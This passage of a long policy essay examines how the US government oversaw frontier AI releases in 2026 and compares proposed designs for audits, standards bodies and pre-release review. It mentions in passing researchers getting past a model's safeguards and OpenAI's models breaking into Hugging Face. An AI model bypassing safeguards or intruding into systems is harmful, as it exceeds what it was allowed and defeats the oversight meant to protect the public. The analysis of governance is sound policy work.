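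Anthropic used some of the remaining time to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that it stops the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers, which makes Fable less useful. If other models could do everything the bypass allowed, the public gained little safety in exchange. But the government may have had evidence that it didn't share, and outsiders can't tell from its letter.

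### Does this show what approval does?

Opponents of licensing can point to these weeks as an example of much of what they predicted. Officials stopped a product on a security theory they did not explain, and they chose OpenAI's customers one at a time. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI complained that the process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others who need them, and hoped it would not become the long-term default. A government that behaves this way after promising not to require licences might do so more often under a licensing law.

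In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball reported that the investor Marc Andreessen and others in the industry blamed people who had warned of AI's dangers for provoking the government. Ball disagreed, because people working on AI policy had spent years trying to inform officials early so that they would not overreact later.

Supporters of oversight argue that the same events show the government had built no institution for the job. Ball's account of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, supports them. A few months earlier, the government had hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run it, but senior officials fired him within days. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis and could not communicate with other agencies. Ball knew nobody in the administration with experience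 of frontier AI. He was due to join OpenAI, so he had a stake in the launch that officials were limiting, but he also thought the government's security concerns were legitimate.

If Ball is right, the officials who wrote the order of 12 June may never have heard from the government's own testers. CAISI did eventually examine both the old and the new safeguards, and its researchers found them extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. So the government had some people who could test safeguards, which weakens the claim that officials cannot understand the technology. But it apparently either did not consult them until after the decision or did not let them speak.

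Even Anthropic, which lost the most, repeated in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Other supporters had asked for a statute before the recall. On the day of the executive order, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, told Roll Call (2026) that Congress should make federal review of advanced models mandatory.

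A statute could correct only some of the faults. It could require a published standard, written reasons and a right of appeal. Clear requirements might also save time, as they did for the heart devices that Stern studied. But a statute couldn't guarantee good staff, because the companies would still pay far more than the government. It also wouldn't protect the regulator from the president, who can now dismiss the head of almost any agency.

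Supporters also have to explain why the improvised process was so quick. Anthropic and OpenAI got answers within three weeks, perhaps partly because the government skipped notices, hearings and appeals, which take time. Both companies could also reach senior officials directly, and those officials had only two cases to consider. A smaller developer, or the tenth applicant in a queue, might have waited much longer. Two cases are too few to settle which reading is right. But while critics often describe oversight as both slow and arbitrary, these approvals were fast and, as far as outsiders can tell, still arbitrary.

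### A framework nobody could read

The administration finished its voluntary framework at the beginning of August. Officials discussed it with several large technology companies at the White House on 4 August, and Forlini (2026) reported that there were no plans to show it to anyone else. The executive order had classified the test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House also would not say when companies would start using the framework, according to The Next Web.

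The government has a good reason to keep the test secret. If developers knew exactly which hacking tasks the NSA used, they could train a model to fail those tasks and stay below the threshold, and hostile governments might learn what American agencies were worried about. This reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, because hostile governments gain little from knowing which agency makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal.

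Five Democratic senators made roughly this distinction in a letter of 3 August, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, explaining how officials would decide that a model was a security risk, which agencies would take part, whether independent experts would help, and how a developer could appeal or fix the problem. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models. This warning is a version of the futility claim, applied to the lack of rules more than to the review itself.

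Secrecy also burdened newcomers. Fortune (2026) reported that the large companies at the meeting knew what the framework contained, while smaller developers did not know which models it covered, where the threshold lay or who the trusted partners were. A small company could not find out whether the model it was training would need review, and the trusted partners might include its competitors. Just Security had anticipated this in early June, when it quoted the law firm A&O Shearman's advice that companies should approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. Companies that already have lawyers and lobbyists in Washington can do this more easily.

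Just Security also suspected that the leading developers would welcome such a system because the government would help protect their position in the market. Later events fit this part of its prediction less well. One leading developer lost its newest model for 19 days, and the other publicly objected to the delay of its own. Companies that like having influence over officials may change their minds when those officials use their discretion against them.

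*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, makes the strongest case that the system invites favouritism. The centre is a progressive think tank that often criticises the president. The article points out that nothing public would stop officials from giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model and approve one from a rival in which he or his family had invested. The article does not claim that either has happened.

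The Center for American Progress has more concrete evidence about Anthropic. The company had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February over the department's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk", and it then received an order, whereas OpenAI received a request. But officials had a plausible reason to treat the two differently, because Anthropic's Fable was already on sale and researchers had got past its safeguards, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 hadn't been launched. The Center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the officials can prove whether the order was a punishment.

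The centre wants the government to keep this power. It asks Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, provided that officials disclose the decision, the developer can go to court and Congress can overrule it. It also notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump had campaigned to repeal, imposed much less on AI companies than the system Trump's administration built.

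### The September accord

The government's approach changed again on 29 September, when Trump announced after a meeting with technology executives that they had signed a voluntary agreement, which he called "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quoted him explaining how it would work: "They're really going to be policing each other." Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the agreement. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

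The accord asks each company for four layers of protection: technical controls on its models, an internal team that monitors their safety, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews whether the company is keeping its promises. At first, these had no deadlines. After meeting with the companies in early December, the White House published the following deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

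| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Make public a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping its promises |

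The accord would hardly delay anyone, because companies would not have to queue or get an official's approval to release a model. They would have 93 days from the signing to hire an auditor and 124 days to convene the committee, and neither task would require them to stop developing or selling models.

The accord is weak because a company can break these promises without breaking a law. The committee deadline is only an aim. The auditor must be in place by New Year's Eve but has no deadline for finishing any work. Each company sets its own minimum standards, so it could meet the January deadline with easy ones. Each also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat. Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own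 oversight.

The roadmap is the only item on the list that a company has agreed to announce. The commitments don't mention publishing the auditor's findings, the internal standards or the committee's conclusions. The president expects the companies to police one another, but this secrecy makes that hard. Google has a strong incentive to expose a careless rival, but the accord gives it no right to inspect OpenAI's safety tests or read its auditor's report. A promise could become legally binding in California if a company wrote it into its published safety framework, because the state can penalise a large developer for violating that document. None of the five commitments requires this.

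The government has put a new group of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of carrying out the accord. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, noted that the force has no statutory authority. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it started work in mid-October on a 120-day clock and told developers to report incidents, warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton may also allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation.

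The force may have more influence than its legal position suggests. Every signatory knows that the Commerce Department withdrew a leading model with a single letter, ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming licences. A company that ignored the accord would have to wonder whether its next model might be withdrawn too. That threat could make companies keep a voluntary promise, but it would bring back the problem of June, because no company can know which failures would prompt the government to act.

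The libertarian Cato Institute, usually sceptical of regulation, was fairly pleased with the companies' voluntary commitment. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Cato's approval shows that at least some opponents of bureaucracy object to permits and agencies more than to auditors and review committees. It is little evidence of whether the auditors and committees will work, because none of the December commitments had yet fallen due.

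The accord will probably change some signatories more than others. OpenAI already had a safety committee on its board and four outside assessors by November, and Anthropic had arranged for a team from METR, so both may be able to meet several deadlines with what they already have. After 31 December, outsiders should be able to read and compare six roadmaps. They will find out whether an auditor found a serious problem, or whether a board committee did anything about it, only if the companies choose to tell them.

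## Designs meant to avoid the faults of a slow agency

The September accord lets each company choose its own auditor and write its own minimum standards. AI companies, members of Congress and scholars proposed several more detailed designs in 2026. Where a licensing agency would write the standard, test each model and decide whether the company may release it, most of these designs divide that work among different bodies. Nobody has tried any of them in full, so the evidence on each one comes from the arrangements it copies, such as accounting standards or self-regulation among stockbrokers, and from how its parts fit together.

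### A narrow power to block

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes a way for government to stop dangerous models without making every company wait for permission. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results, with a report on overall risk every six months.

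Each company would also have to engage an outside evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine the company's most capable models, put questions to the company, and publish a review saying whether it disagrees. A government agency could then act in four situations:

- The company has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
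- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists optional restraints on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for each penalty or forbidding it to act on its own estimate of the risk.

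This is milder than the aircraft certification that Amodei compared his proposal to. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of plane until the FAA has approved it, whereas an AI company could release a model and answer to the agency afterwards. There would be no queue, and officials would have little room for arbitrary decisions. But if the agency couldn't act on its own view of the risk, it couldn't step in when a qualified evaluator with enough time made an honest mistake. Officials might know from classified intelligence that a model was dangerous and still have no grounds to stop it.

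Anthropic also worries that companies will shop for lenient evaluators. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones at random, paid by government or a common industry fund. Similar changes made auditors in Gujarat more honest, but Anthropic presents its suggestions as possibilities, not requirements.

Some members of Congress want broader powers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). According to Gadinis, Senate Republican leader John Thune wants an office that can block a model's release, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place. The office Thune wants would face all the objections to a licence unless its statute set a standard and a deadline.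 Sanders's pause has no fixed end. It would give companies a strong reason to want the agency set up quickly, but if it bound only American developers and lasted more than about seven months, it would use up their average lead over Chinese developers.

### Private auditors with a government licence

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft in June 2026, relies on private auditors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, CAISI would license the auditors, and every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. The auditor would check whether the company follows its own safety framework and whether that framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The second check is an improvement on most audit proposals, which would let a company pass by following a weak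 framework.

A company could release a model without an official's approval, but breaking the transparency rules could cost it up to $1 million a day. A year-long violation could therefore cost up to $365 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court for an injunction.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) justifies private auditors by calling them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator", which is more an assertion than an argument. Dean Ball gives better reasons in *Hyperdimensional*. Private bodies can pay experts far more than government can, buy computing power quickly and experiment with new methods, such as continuous audits that use AI. Foreign governments may also trust them more than an arm of the American government.

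The draft has two weak points. The company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants used to, and nobody could sue an auditor over losses from a model it had audited. Few firms would enter the business without that immunity, because one disaster could bankrupt any auditor. But the immunity leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for carelessness, so the scheme still depends on CAISI noticing a bad auditor.

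*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that companies could choose to join a certification scheme and receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete, with safeguards against a race to the lowest standard. Anthropic opposes giving companies immunity in return for compliance. The protection is worth most to a company when courts would otherwise hold it liable, which is also when victims lose most by being unable to sue. Ball has since suggested other incentives to join. Government could buy only from certified companies, and insurers might refuse to cover uncertified ones.

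Both Ball and the House draft would mainly regulate companies, not models. Ball points out that several laws' thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but owed much of their ability to a later stage of training. An auditor of the whole company can also examine models used only internally. But a law still has to define which companies it covers. The House draft's revenue test would exempt a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but not yet sold anything. Anthropic's test, which also counts research spending, would cover that laboratory.

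Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that audits under the draft federal bill would take place twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, though Trahan is a Democrat. One objection was that the draft would override state laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years. In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose duties increase with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI endorsed it, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

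### A standards body that the industry pays for

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* to put one national body in charge of both standards and tests. It would resemble FINRA. The industry would provide most of its money, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would write tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception, and update them perhaps every quarter. At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States, even if it came from abroad or had open weights.

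Hassabis would define a frontier model by its test scores. That avoids the main fault of thresholds based on computing power, which would have missed DeepSeek's efficient model. But a company could train a model to score just below the cutoff, so some tests would have to stay secret. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write tests that the companies have not seen.

The idea attracted people who usually dislike regulation. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, thought it better than direct government regulation. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would supervise the new body. Gadinis writes that in the Treasury's version the body would report to a Treasury official instead. Hassabis told Axios that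 he hoped to have the body working by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026), but the September accord did not create one.

FINRA's own record is mixed. Its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, while the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Zero is strikingly low, even if SLCG may be a harsh judge because it advises firms that bring securities lawsuits.

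*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy at the Council on Foreign Relations, raises five questions that a FINRA for AI would have to settle.

The first requirement is independence, because companies would be paying for their own evaluation, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 crisis. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, but public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore keep AI companies' money from influencing the definition of "safe" and have the companies pay for shared testing equipment instead.

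FINRA never had to deal with national security, but a body with early access to every company's best models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. Too much secrecy would turn it into an intelligence agency without the usual safeguards, while avoiding secret work might leave the models' most dangerous abilities unexamined. This risk would grow as the body did its job better, and none of the six claims covers it.

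European and Asian allies may not accept the judgement of a body that American companies pay for, and the public may distrust it if it ignores jobs and privacy. Companies currently decide what evaluators may see, one release at a time, and they employ most of the people able to do the testing. A statute could guarantee access more easily than it could supply skilled testers.

The last question is how to measure the systems. Models soon score so highly on a test that it stops distinguishing between them, and a certificate becomes unreliable when the system changes. Hassabis's quarterly updates would help with old tests, but there is not yet a test for loss of control to update. His condition that the tests prove reliable before they become compulsory is therefore sensible, though it could postpone the compulsory stage indefinitely. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a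 precise plan for moving to that stage.

### How much an auditor can vouch for

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance to show how much trust a passed audit deserves, which can vary widely. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, depends less on the company's statements and considers the company as a whole. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company that mattered to the result. Nobody can yet perform audits at levels 3 and 4.

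Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, in the near term, for the companies closest to the frontier. This can help anyone drafting a law avoid requiring proof that a company is not deceiving its auditor, which no auditor can supply. By the same scale, a review such as METR's in October supports only limited conclusions, because it relied on Anthropic's internal report.

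Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would combine occasional deep reviews of a company's management with automated checks of the fastest-changing systems, and add a review after a major release or a serious incident. A yearly certificate would suit this industry poorly. At the recent rate, the leading model would change three or four times between audits even under the House draft's twice-yearly schedule.

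They want the auditors inspected by a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, whose inspections seem to have improved financial audits. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but don't settle on one. A more demanding level of audit would also cost more, and they leave open how a new company with little revenue would afford it.

### Who can dismiss the overseer

Congress used to shield some regulators from politics by giving commissioners fixed terms and letting the president remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving such a reason. She sued, and the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. Gadinis reads the ruling as allowing a president to dismiss the head of any federal agency except the Federal Reserve.

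The ruling would apply to the agency in Anthropic's framework, to Thune's office and to the SEC commissioners who might supervise a FINRA for AI. It matters less for CAISI, whose director the Commerce Secretary would appoint under the House draft.

A president could misuse this control to block a company he disliked or protect one he favoured. Anthropic's restraints mainly address the first danger. A court could throw out an unjustified ban, but the restraints can't force officials to act against a favoured company. The House draft addresses the second danger better, because state attorneys general could receive the audit reports and enforce the national standard themselves, so that, in the words of Trahan's office, "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". They have political ambitions of their own, but they don't answer to the president.

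Gadinis wants an independent board outside government to set the rules frontier developers must follow, and auditors to verify that they comply. His model is international accounting. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee in London to write common standards. For a quarter of a century the committee was, in his word, a "club", and the SEC refused to recognise its rules until it reformed. Since 2001 the members of its successor board have worked full-time, without ties to firms, on salaries from a foundation they don't control. In 2009 securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

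This is an attractive answer to both capture and presidential control. But the accountants took 28 years to make their board independent, and did so because a government agency had something they wanted. An AI board would need similar leverage, perhaps from large customers or insurers that refused to deal with a company without a clean audit. It would also have to write standards for dangers that nobody can yet measure well, without the centuries of bookkeeping that accountants could draw on. The board could not stop a release, so a company that preferred a bad audit to a delay could go ahead.

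### When the reviewer runs out of time

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) tackles delay most directly. It proposes that CAISI test the most capable models before release, assess their safeguards and recommend changes, all by a deadline set in law. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked people or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty. CAISI could not block a release even if it finished on time, but the company would have to publish the findings and its response. The June plan did not give CAISI the power to limit access to dangerous models, although Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all favoured bodies with that power.

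*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, criticises the deadline in OpenAI's plan. It borrows OpenAI's title because it goes through the plan line by line. Khan objects that the review would be weakest just when CAISI was busiest, and that a regulator's lack of staff would count as permission. This criticism does not apply to Anthropic's framework or the House draft, which have no such clause.

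A simple calculation shows how much spare staff a deadline requires. Suppose companies release an average of two frontier models a month at unpredictable times, each review takes the full month allowed, and any model is released unreviewed if CAISI has no free team. If releases follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, the results are as follows.

| Reviews CAISI can do in a month | Models released without review | Share of capacity in use |
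|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 86% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 11% | 59% |
| 4 | 4% | 48% |
| 5 | 1% | 40% |

An office with just enough staff for the average month would miss more than a quarter of the models, because some months have four releases and others have none. To miss only 4 per cent, it would need so many reviewers that on average half of them had no review to do. They could use the time to write better tests or recheck older models, but an office staffed to avoid delays would still look wasteful, and politicians could easily criticise it for that.

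The rule for missed deadlines also determines who wants the office to have enough money. If a release must wait for a late review, companies lose revenue and have a reason to lobby for more reviewers. They lose nothing if they can release the model anyway, and the public, which then bears the risk, probably never hears about it.

OpenAI partly answers this by proposing that the tests become compulsory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. But an office can lose staff after gaining them. Kahn reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that he had replaced a director whom officials fired within days.

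Oversight can still work under a deadline. Until 1962, a new drug could go on sale automatically unless the FDA acted within 60 days, or 180 if it postponed the deadline, yet the agency kept thalidomide off the American market. Unlike the FDA, which could refuse a drug, CAISI could not refuse a model under OpenAI's plan, so missing the deadline would only mean losing a warning that the company might have ignored anyway. If Hassabis's compulsory scheme had the same clause, missing the deadline would mean losing the power to stop a dangerous model.

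Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. With a 30-day review and a single 15-day extension, a company would wait at most 45 days, or 38 per cent of a four-month period at the frontier. A law could also let the company release the model to a limited group when the deadline passed and to everyone when the review ended, which would give both the company and the reviewers a reason to finish. Under either design, the review period should start only when the company has given the reviewers full access. Otherwise, a company could win permission by handing over its model late.

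### Examiners who stay, and capacity before rules

Resident examiners, like those in banks, would avoid much of the rush before a release. An examiner inside an AI company could watch a model develop and have most of the answers before launch. Six examiners at each of five frontier companies would cost $15 million a year at $500,000 per examiner, which equals CAISI's current budget. The House draft would raise that budget to $100 million and let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal government scale, which would make the examiners affordable. Khan argues that governments usually delegate inspections to private auditors when there are too many to do themselves, and that with about five companies a government could do the work directly.

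Koonin saw merit in this model but warned that it could turn into paperwork, and examiners in California would not settle his doubts about verifying foreign data centres. Examiners who work alongside a company may also grow too close to it, as the FAA's experience with Boeing suggests. Rotating them between companies would reduce that risk, but some of what each had learned would be lost.

All of these designs need experts whom the government does not yet have, so the order of the steps matters. OpenAI wants a national law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress cancels the state laws before CAISI has working tests, neither will be in place for a time. Even defining what a law covers can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents it covered.

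The "radical optionality" approach is to build capacity now and decide on binding rules later. A government would hire experts, collect information and prepare its legal powers, so that it could act quickly once it knew what to require. This is a reasonable response to Collingridge's dilemma, and it resembles Anthropic's move from supporting transparency laws to asking for a power to block.

The approach needs an agreed sign that "later" has arrived. Otherwise companies can always say that the evidence is incomplete, and officials who lose patience may improvise, as they did in June. A law could name the trigger in advance, for instance by making testing compulsory once two independent evaluators find that a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon. The government would then have to keep its experts through years when they seemed to have little to do.

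### The designs against the six claims

The ratings in the table are for each design as its supporters describe it, with adequate staff. "Open" means that the design does little to address the objection, though the problem may not occur.

| Design | Delay | Ignorance | Cost to newcomers | Capture | Arbitrariness | Futility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Mostly answered: no queue | Partly: outside evaluators | Mostly answered: size thresholds | Partly: random assignment is optional | Mostly answered: listed violations and courts | Partly: can stop American releases |
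| OpenAI's plan | Answered: fixed deadline | Partly: needs a stronger CAISI | Partly: threshold not yet set | Partly: companies help develop the tests | Mostly answered: no official can refuse | Open: companies may ignore findings |
| House draft | Answered: no permission needed | Mostly answered: private experts | Mostly answered: revenue threshold | Open: companies hire their auditors | Partly: auditors may disagree | Partly: fines and injunctions |
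| Hassabis's standards body | Partly: up to 30 days | Mostly answered: industry money for experts | Partly: only frontier models | Open: industry funds it | Partly: common tests, but weak measures | Partly: would cover foreign models released in America |
| Ball's 2025 certification plan | Answered: no permission needed | Mostly answered: private experts | Partly: companies may opt out | Partly: safeguards against lenient certifiers | Partly: certifiers may differ | Open: companies may opt out |
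| Gadinis's standards board | Answered: no permission needed | Partly: measures are lacking | Open: audit costs | Mostly answered: members independent of industry | Mostly answered: one written standard | Open: cannot stop a release |
| Resident examiners | Mostly answered: work starts early | Mostly answered: constant access | Open: depends on who is covered | Open: closeness to the company | Partly: judgement varies | Partly: only if they can give orders |
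| Capacity first, rules later | Answered for now | Mostly answered: builds expertise | Answered for now | Partly: expertise helps | Open: no rules yet | Open: no power used yet |
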